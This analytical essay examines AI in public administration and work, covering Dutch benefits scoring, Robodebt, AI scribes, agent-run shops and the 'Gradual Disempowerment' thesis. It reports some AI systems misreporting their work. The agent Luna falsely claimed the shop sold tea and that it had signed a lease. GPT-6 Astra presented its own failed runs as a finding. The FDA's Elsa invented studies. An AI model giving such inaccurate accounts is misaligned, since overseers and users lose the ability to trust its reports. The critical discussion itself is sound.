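In the Netherlands, the state pays part of the cost of childcare and parents pay the rest. For years the tax authority treated this benefit as all or nothing. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000. A mother who could document only €1,700 of her €2,000 share would have had to repay the full €10,000. As in Australia, the burden of proof fell on the citizen, and many parents never learned which document was missing.

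Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch case involved a learned model, which the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications for risk. The model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) cites this as a case in which AI falsely accused 30,000 parents of fraud. But the model only helped choose whom to investigate. Officials made the accusations, and the all-or-nothing rule turned small gaps into ruinous debts. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the parents it selected would still have faced that rule.

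Human review long failed to help, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Lawyers for the parents, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the parents' case. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

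### Hartzog and Silbey's case against AI in institutions

Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the press. Their definition of AI includes automated decision systems as well as language models. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises their view that AI usually does this damage while working as intended, rather than through misuse.

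Hartzog and Silbey make a three-part argument, beginning with the claim that AI erodes expertise. They conclude that the institution is worse off even when the software is right, because officials get less practice and have less to pass on to their successors. When the software is wrong, someone has to find and correct the mistake.

Second, AI cuts short the decision-making process, in which institutions need moments when someone can question a rule or refuse to follow it. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm. They also imagine a taxpayer who learns she owes $100,000. The tax office can't explain how its AI system reached the figure, but assures her that the system is unbiased and makes no calculation errors. Without an explanation, she can't contest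 the reasons for the decision or tell whether the office would treat someone else in her position the same way.

Third, AI isolates people. Officials who consult software instead of one another have fewer chances to argue, learn to live with their differences and develop a shared commitment to their work. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which 42 per cent of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy.

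Two examples come from the American government in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, used AI to target immigrants and to combine federal data that agencies had kept apart to protect privacy and due process. The Food and Drug Administration used an AI system called Elsa for part of its work approving medicines, and staff reported that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented real ones.

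Elsa's errors are harder to challenge as a group than Robodebt's were. Robodebt used the same faulty method for everyone, so a single court case could discredit hundreds of thousands of debts. A language model like Elsa may invent evidence in one file and handle the next correctly. A ruling on the first file would be little evidence of an error in the second, and the office would have to check a random sample of files to find out how often the model goes wrong.

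Robodebt supports the second part of the argument. Once officials no longer spoke to recipients or looked at their files, they had far fewer chances to notice that a debt made no sense. But the scheme also shows that people do not always provide the safeguard Hartzog and Silbey hope for. Lawyers objected before it began, and other officials worked around them. The inquiry found that some public servants had been dishonest and colluded to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. It also found that the ombudsman and the appeals tribunal had done nothing effective to stop it.

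### Were the old offices any better?

Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* summarizes a reply to Hartzog and Silbey by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school. He says they seem to be comparing AI with institutions as they ought to work, with open deliberation and a shared purpose, and that real ones don't operate this way. The Dutch grants office case supports his point, because a human being made the decision about the student with the car and it was no less arbitrary. Hartzog and Silbey do accept that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time.

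In a review for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz notes that Perlman's law school is enthusiastic about AI and that Perlman drafted the reply with the help of the AI model Claude. Readers therefore have a reason to check Perlman's examples, but the question is still valid. Horwitz also sees a deeper disagreement about risk. Perlman wants to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the danger so great and so hard to reverse that institutions should act before they have proof.

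Precaution makes most sense where an office could not easily go back to human decisions. The Dutch agency that took over speeding fines no longer needed staff who could make a legal judgement about each case. If an office lets such people go and the software then fails, training replacements may take years. The office risks much less by trying a tool that finds missing documents while caseworkers still make the decisions.

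Hartzog and Silbey's general claim is too strong, because the expert systems that Groothuis and Svensson studied improved decisions. Hartzog and Silbey define AI so broadly that they can hardly distinguish such systems from others. They are more convincing about offices that can't give reasons for their decisions. An official may also hide her real reasons, but she knows that a court can question her.

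### When citizens have AI too

Perlman also points out that many people have no lawyer. Their choice is between imperfect help from AI and no help.

An AI assistant could have helped the woman in the Robodebt example by explaining that her benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, asking when she had started at the shop, telling her which bank statements would prove it, and drafting a request for review. She would have had to check its legal claims, because a made-up rule could damage a good case. The assistant couldn't have recovered payslips from a shop that had closed, or helped someone who never received the letter. It would also have had to guess how the agency had calculated the debt, because the letters did not explain this.

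If offices published their rules, an AI assistant helping a citizen would not have to guess at them. Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies put their decision trees and checklists online so that citizens could check decisions themselves. Few people would have had the patience to work through them, but an AI assistant could do it in seconds. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Giving citizens the same access would let a benefit recipient enter her real earnings for each fortnight and see where the official calculation went wrong.

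Cheap help would also produce more objections. Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5,000 wrong. If one in ten of the people it has wronged objects, and nobody else does, it has 500 objections to review. If AI assistants lead half of the wronged people and 2 per cent of everyone else to object, it has 2,500 justified objections and 1,900 unjustified ones. Up to 2,000 more people could have a wrong decision corrected, but the reviewers would have almost nine times as much work.

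Objections could give the office a financial reason to fix its rules, as phone calls did in the earlier example of the bad form. An office that has to pay for 4,400 reviews may find it cheaper to correct the rule that causes most of them. It could also demand more documents with each objection or limit how many it accepts, as arXiv did with papers. This would shorten the queue but would be hardest on people with a good case and few records.

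## Are office workers and professionals becoming assistants to AI?

A council with 4,400 objections to review could give much of the work to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent would read each file, compare the payslips with the original award, draft a decision and update the record. The caseworker would give the agent access to the housing database, explain an unwritten local rule, fetch a paper lease from the archive, check the draft and sign it.

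Office workers have usually planned their own work and used software for parts of it. Here the agent plans and produces the work, and the caseworker supplies what it lacks. She might welcome the change if the agent does the typing and she can spend her mornings with tenants, but she might also become answerable for hundreds of decisions she had no time to think about.

### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

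In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the novelist and journalist Cory Doctorow describes these two outcomes as becoming a centaur or a reverse centaur. A centaur is a person whom a machine assists, like a human head on a strong and tireless body, while a reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. The Publishers Weekly review of his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, gives cyclists and people with hearing aids as examples of centaurs, and an assembly-line worker as a reverse centaur.

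Doctorow's main case is a freelancer who wrote a summer reading guide that the publisher Hearst put out in 2025. The guide was full of books that a chatbot had made up. Jason Koebler, a reporter at 404 Media, then noticed that the same man had written almost all of a 64-page supplement. Koebler had worked on similar lists as an intern, in a team of three led by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department.

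Doctorow concludes that the writer's real job was to check an AI's articles on a schedule that made checking impossible, and to take the blame for its mistakes. He concedes that nobody knows whether the writer's boss told him to use AI, so the case is better evidence of an impossible workload than of a person taking orders from a machine.

Doctorow contrasts the freelancer's experience with his own. He once wanted to quote a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he used a program on his laptop to transcribe 30 hours of audio. He searched the text, found the quotation and checked it against the recording. Like the freelancer, he had to check a machine's output, but he had only one sentence to check and had decided for himself how to use the program.

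An invented example shows how much the workload matters. An editor checks articles written by an AI, each containing 20 factual claims, two of them false. She needs six minutes to check a claim, so she can check 80 in an eight-hour day, and she catches every false claim she checks.

| Articles she must approve each day | Share of claims she can check | False claims she lets through |
|---|---|---|
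| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 50% | 8 |
| 16 | 25% | 24 |

The AI is equally accurate in every row, and so is the editor. Her employer's quota determines whether her approval means anything.

Checking AI's work may be an unappealing job even when workers have enough time to do it. In *The Reverse Centaur*, Blodgett (2026) describes a software engineer's pleasure in handing tedious tasks to AI, but calls it depressing and alienating when agents write all the code and engineers only grade it.

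Doctorow's image of the reverse centaur has held up better than his view of the technology. He wrote in 2025 that AI was a bubble and could not do the jobs of the people it replaced. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, compares his scepticism to predicting in the 1990s that nobody would use the internet. But the distinction between centaurs and reverse centaurs doesn't depend on AI being bad. An editor with 16 articles a day would be in much the same position if only one claim in a hundred were false, though she would have fewer mistakes to answer for.

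### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator. Operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

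Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that public attention focused on them and overlooked the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. She sees the same danger for the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, and the driver faced possible manslaughter charges when Elish wrote.

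Doctorow thinks the freelance writer was paid to take the blame. In Elish's account, a person can end up with the blame without anyone planning it. A council could create a moral crumple zone by accident if it still had the caseworker sign every decision but gave the agent all the work through which she used to learn about the case. A caseworker reading a fluent but mistaken decision may have no warning that something is wrong, whereas Three Mile Island's operators had alarms.

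### Work that grows to fill the time saved

Most office workers who use AI have chosen to, and many enjoy it. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied such workers at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Between April and December 2025, they observed work in person two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but set no targets for using them, unlike the employers with token leaderboards.

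Employees worked faster, during more of the day and on more kinds of tasks. Product managers and designers began to write code. People sent prompts at lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks, so that the AI could keep working without them. They also ran several agents at once, and so switched attention and checked outputs all day. As others noticed the faster pace, they came to expect it, and people relied more on AI to keep up. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

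Much of this fits the hopeful reading, in which people direct agents and do more of what they choose. A designer who can build her own prototype no longer has to wait for an engineer. But engineers at the company spent more time reviewing and correcting code that colleagues had produced with AI, and finishing work colleagues had left half done. The hopeful reading may fit the designer, but the engineer who repairs her code now has checking work he never asked for.

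People also judged the change differently during the work than afterwards. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said that employees spoke of momentum while they were prompting and experimenting. When they looked back over their work as a whole, some described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. The developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this from his own work and, in a blog post about the study, called the productivity boost exhausting.

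The study followed one company and had no comparison group, so a busy year could account for some of the strain. It also doesn't report how many hours people spent checking AI output. At the Philippine recruitment firm, recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews as their own, though they no longer had to conduct the interviews. An employer that counts only the drafts an agent produces will overlook the time people spend reviewing them.

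### When an agent does the hiring

A few experiments put an AI agent in the manager's place. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run small businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers.

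The workers do what the software can't. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock shelves while Luna handles inventory, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs has since used the same method at its café, where the lead agent posted a barista job, screened CVs, held telephone interviews and made offers, Fortune (2026) reports.

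Luna made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that it also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after having trouble with a drop-down list of countries. Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not, and that it had signed the lease, which legally required a human notary. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post Andon Labs published under Luna's name, the agent reported growing revenue and a new book club after 13 days. Given what Luna said about the tea and the lease, the shop's financial accounts would be better evidence. KTVU reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

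The shop's attendants have a human employer, Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and could presumably overrule Luna if a schedule made no sense. They take daily instructions from software, but they serve a company that wants to find out whether software can give instructions.

RentAHuman, launched in February 2026 and intended as a business, is a website where AI agents find people for physical errands. Semafor reported advertisements offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 to play exhibition badminton. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

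Far more people wanted this work than could get it. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* quotes a count of more than 518,000 registered workers by mid-February, or about 47 for each of the roughly 11,000 tasks. That count may be too high, because Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that when the site claimed 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 errand to collect something from a post office drew 30 applicants but remained undone. A reporter spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

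RentAHuman says it has since found more substantial uses. Its entry with the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat, which it calls an operational experiment. The entry gives no figures for how many people earn money through the site. These businesses show that an AI agent can recruit people and give them tasks, but they are poor evidence that many people already depend on an agent for a living.

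### Doctors, records and AI scribes

The American Association for Physician Leadership has reprinted Ranganathan and Ye's article, and doctors have good reason to be wary of software that promises to save time. An electronic record helps the next doctor, the hospital's managers and the insurer, but the doctor who sees the patient has to fill it in. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* cites a finding that 75 per cent of clinicians thought electronic records contributed to symptoms of burnout. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* quotes a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31 per cent said they spent more than six hours a week on records after their shifts.

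Some hospitals responded by hiring extra staff, called scribes, to type the records. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that scribes cut the time doctors in two academic emergency departments spent on documentation by 36 per cent.

An AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects. In a simulation of primary care, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took 36.3 per cent of a visit without an AI scribe and 11.2 per cent with one. But the visits did not become significantly shorter, and clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the drafts.

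The best evidence from real clinics comes from randomised trials. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, one scribe reduced the load by 39.9 points and the other by 31.7, and work exhaustion also fell.

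The evidence that scribes save time is weaker. When the review pooled the available studies, doctors with AI scribes spent about a quarter of a standard deviation less time on documentation, but the margin of error ranges from a very large saving to a sizeable increase. Doctors may feel relieved mainly because correcting a draft is less tiring than writing one from scratch.

Results on burnout also vary. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems. After 30 days with an AI scribe, the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent. The study was not randomised, and the scribe's novelty may have affected the results over such a short period. Based on the systematic review's estimates, another clinic might see no improvement in burnout. A few commercial products also dominate the research.

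A doctor who uses an AI scribe resembles the editor in the invented example, since both check and approve a machine's text. But the doctor can compare a short note with a conversation she has just had, and the scribe replaces writing she would otherwise have done. Other medical software gives clinicians something new to check. AI that marks suspicious areas on scans and AI that raises sepsis alerts each increased clinicians' workload in a single study cited by the review.

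The clinic decides how to use any time a scribe saves. Suppose a scribe saves a doctor an hour of evening paperwork and the clinic adds four 15-minute appointments to her day. She goes home no earlier and has four more notes to check, while the clinic earns four more fees. Patients benefit from getting appointments sooner, and the 263 clinicians did report better access to urgent care. Payment rules could also use up the time saved. If an insurer pays more for fuller records, a clinic has a reason to want longer notes, and the insurer then has a reason to demand more proof.

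Agents may relieve other office workers of data entry too. OpenAI lists online forms and customer records among the tasks its GPT-6 Astra model can handle. It reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Such an agent could fill in the rent form from the tenant's payslips, though it would still have to enter one number for her income.

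### How long will people check the work?

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested how much of its own work AI can do unaided. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements for its employees. Every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

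Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Only a checker who understood how the experiment worked would have noticed the mistake.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because every sentence in an answer can be correct while the answer leaves out something important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, describes a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that if the sale was delayed, she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027.

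Epoch repeated its test in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in a follow-up article for Epoch. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Software engineers with early access to GPT-6 Astra were more impressed. After extensive practical use, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, put it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The type of work may partly explain the difference. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that call for judgement, and programmers can often test code by running it.

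People stop checking AI work once the checks find few errors. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff have partly automated that step in their daily work. Suppose, using invented figures, that checking a document costs an employer £20 in staff time and catches nine errors in ten, and that each missed error costs £400. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5.6 per cent of documents contain an error. If a missed error costs £40,000, checking is worthwhile if more than about one document in 1,800 contains an error. People will therefore probably go on checking tax advice and medical notes for longer than they check simple charts.

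The calculation also depends on who pays for errors. If the office bears only £100 of the £400 and tenants bear the rest, it saves money by dropping the check as soon as the error rate falls below 22 per cent.

An employer can also have a reason to keep a checker who catches almost no errors. If a law requires a named person to approve each decision, or if customers and courts blame whoever signed, her signature is valuable even when she has no time to read what she signs. Her job would be safe for as long as somebody needs to be responsible, but she would be in the moral crumple zone every day. The council could test whether its caseworkers were in this position by slipping known errors into a few drafts and counting how many they caught. If they missed most of them, the council could give them fewer files or take their names off the decisions.

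If AI replaced the caseworker, she would no longer do the work or take the blame for it, but she would also have less bargaining power. Of her original tasks, visiting the archive might last longest, because the leases there have not yet been scanned.

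## Could these changes add up to a permanent loss of human influence?

As long as the council needs caseworkers, they have some influence over it, because claims will pile up if they refuse to sign decisions, go on strike or leave for other jobs. They lose that influence if AI can do all of their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if employers, governments and audiences everywhere came to need people less, humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its users asked.

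### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
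4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system can spread to the others. A company with economic power can use it to change the law, for example.
6. If enough systems drift, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes. In the worst case they could not even keep themselves alive.

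The second step depends on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they want to earn money, and customers can buy it because they earn money too, so nobody has to vote for coffee to be available. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

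States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also has to keep its soldiers' loyalty, since they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture also depends on people. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them, but it could last much longer if AI systems could pass it on without human followers.

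Pensioners are a difficulty for this argument. They do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, partly because they vote. Australia's courts also ruled in favour of Robodebt's victims, many of whom had been out of work. Explicit influence can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both groups live among workers whom the state does need, and who want these groups protected because they have parents, expect to grow old and may lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen its absence. That may be true, but the lack of any such case also makes the second step hard to test.

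### The comparison with oil states

The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues draw on 1987 work on these states by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become independent of its citizens in the same way.

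Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 it spends by taxing people's wages and purchases. If a tenth of workers go on strike, the government loses about £8. If AI companies later supply £90 in tax and ordinary people only £10, the same strike costs about £1. The government also has less to gain from schools and hospitals that keep people fit for work. If AI runs much of its police and army as well, it has less to fear from protests.

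The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where the state gets its money. But oil states still need human officials and soldiers. An AI-funded state might not, which would leave its citizens in a weaker position than any in the historical record.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

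Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

A hypothetical economy shows how the first could turn into the second. It produces 100 units a year, of which consumers buy 70. Decades later it produces 1,000 units, mostly for AI companies that trade with one another, and consumers buy 140. People are twice as rich, but their choices now direct 14 per cent of the economy instead of 70. Then AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, and the cost of housing, food and heating triples. Someone whose income has doubled, but who spends all of it on these necessities, can now buy only two-thirds as much as at the start.

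Prosperity could hide the early stage of this loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect that this stage, which they call relative disempowerment, might come with rapid economic growth, less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's cultural position at this stage to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

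### How one loss could lead to another

Societies have checks and balances, so a state might restrain companies that no longer need workers. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this will be enough. The first is that companies can also influence the state. A state can regulate the tobacco industry, but the industry spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes.

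The second is that one system can protect people from another only by taking on more power itself. Suppose AI replaces the caseworker and the government pays her a basic income. This solves her immediate problem, but she now depends on payments from a government that used to need her taxes. An official who dislikes her politics therefore has a new way to pressure her.

The third is that the same incentives apply everywhere. Companies want cheaper work, states want an advantage over rivals, and some people want AI companions. Humanity could lose influence without any of them wanting it to.

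Kulveit and colleagues show how losses of human influence could spread, but they don't estimate how quickly this would happen or whether courts, voters and unions would reverse the losses more quickly. The conclusion that the loss would be permanent depends on which process is faster.

### Laws and culture made for machines

Much of the paper is about people whom institutions no longer need. A few passages are closer to inversion because they describe people who remain involved and have to adapt. In one extreme scenario, AI systems draft and interpret most legislation, and the rules "optimize for machine-compatibility over human understanding". Citizens would then have to ask an AI to find out what the law required of them.

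Such a law might work well in some respects. For example, a rent-support rule with 4,000 conditions could match help to need better than the single income figure does. A tenant's AI assistant would tell her what she will receive, and the amount would usually be fair. When it wasn't, she couldn't tell her councillor which condition to change, and the councillor couldn't work it out either. Tax law is already too complicated for many taxpayers, but accountants and members of parliament can read the parts they need. A council could also ask an AI model to write simpler rules and test them on past cases.

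Kulveit and colleagues also expect that human creators may cater mainly to AI systems as these make up more of the audience, much as creators now cater to recommendation algorithms. Sellers already have a reason to cater to AI systems, because Laurito and colleagues found that language models often prefer machine-written text. For now, someone selling a kettle also has a reason to please people, since she hopes a person will buy it. A songwriter whose listeners were mostly AI agents would not have that reason.

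An early case of culture adapted to machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and users could later use a few lines of text to get other companies' models to imitate it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it did little harm.

As AI handles more conversation and entertainment, people who avoid it could miss more of what others share. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might eventually need AI to take part in some areas of culture, just as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system. The point applies at least as well to public services, where the rent applicant already has no alternative to the form. Dependence alone is a weak objection, since few people mind needing a telephone, but it matters more when people can't influence what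 they depend on.

### From adapting to being replaced

Most of the evidence about AI and work concerns people whom employers still need. A packer has little say over her rate, but Amazon could not ship its orders without packers. The drivers at Reagan National Airport could push up fares because the app depended on their cars. Workers who have been replaced lose this leverage because they have no labour to withdraw. The findings on injuries, pay and stress therefore describe an earlier stage than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. Bad conditions now don't show that the later stage is coming.

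Adapting to an AI system can make people easier to replace. At the Dutch student grants office, standardising decisions for the computer was the first step towards taking them away from officials. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. If the council stops training caseworkers in housing law, an AI agent will look better three years later, partly because the caseworkers have become less skilled.

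But adaptation can also keep people in work. The attendants at Andon Market have jobs because software can't restock shelves. And a capable model can replace people who never adapted their work to AI, since it can read their untidy files as they are.

Wages are a poor early warning. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. One possible reason is that when AI does nine of a caseworker's ten tasks, the work still can't be finished until she does the tenth, so an hour of her time becomes more valuable. But once only a few such tasks remain in the whole economy, too many people compete for them, and wages fall. Rising wages would therefore be consistent with both a later collapse and a future in which people's work remains valuable for good.

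To connect the two stages, researchers would need to follow the same workplaces for years and see whether those that standardised work the most went on to replace the most people. They would also need to know whether replaced workers lose influence outside work, for instance because politicians pay less attention to them, and whether they ever regain it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that lose the ability to contest AI decisions, but a simulation can't show that this happens in real ones.

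### What people hand over to a chatbot

People might also lose influence while still involved, by letting AI form their opinions or speak for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two researchers had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

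They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above nature when she doesn't really value them more. Or she might be short of time and submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't say what she thinks. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars is no less able to go where she wants.

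A conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a Claude model grade that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user who said she regretted sending a message.

| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
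|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions across her life to the AI | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health. In software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use, the rate was below 1 per cent.

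The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never return to the chat to say so. The grading is also rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still often disagree. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and because it treats each conversation separately, it can't show whether a person grows more dependent over time.

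Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher than average share of positive ratings. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users regretted something they had done. Users marked down the harm they noticed, so a company that trains its assistant on such ratings would learn little about harm that users missed.

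Disempowerment potential became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. New models came out around then, but the people who chose to give ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

The study links these changes to gradual disempowerment, starting with competition between people. People will probably have to compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI agents. Suppose one local newspaper's editor spends a day on each editorial, while a rival paper's editor approves an AI draft in ten minutes. The rival paper publishes more and wins readers, and the opinions it prints gradually become the model's. A person still holds the editor's job, but human values have less influence on what the town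 reads.

In this way, people could lose influence by adapting, without being replaced. The study doesn't show that this is happening, though. Its highest rates come from conversations about private life, and its lowest from technical fields such as software development. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment.

### Would people fight back?

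In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios hardly react. Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. Jedlička reads their feedback loops as only ever making things worse, and wants to include negative feedback, which counteracts a change as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room.

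Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies into those who depend on the industry and those who lose by it, and thinks open conflict between them is possible.

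People's beliefs about AI will matter as well as what it does. When enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Expectations could also change what happens with AI, since people who expect it to take over may, if there are enough of them, act to prevent that long before it could happen. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a disruption of this kind that is strong enough to redirect AI itself. The path may also differ from place to place, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently.

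There are some signs of resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 14 per cent said they would be comfortable with one nearby. Many opponents may care more about their electricity bills than about human influence, but their opposition could still slow AI. The Robodebt ruling and the closure of Amazon's token leaderboard were also negative feedback.

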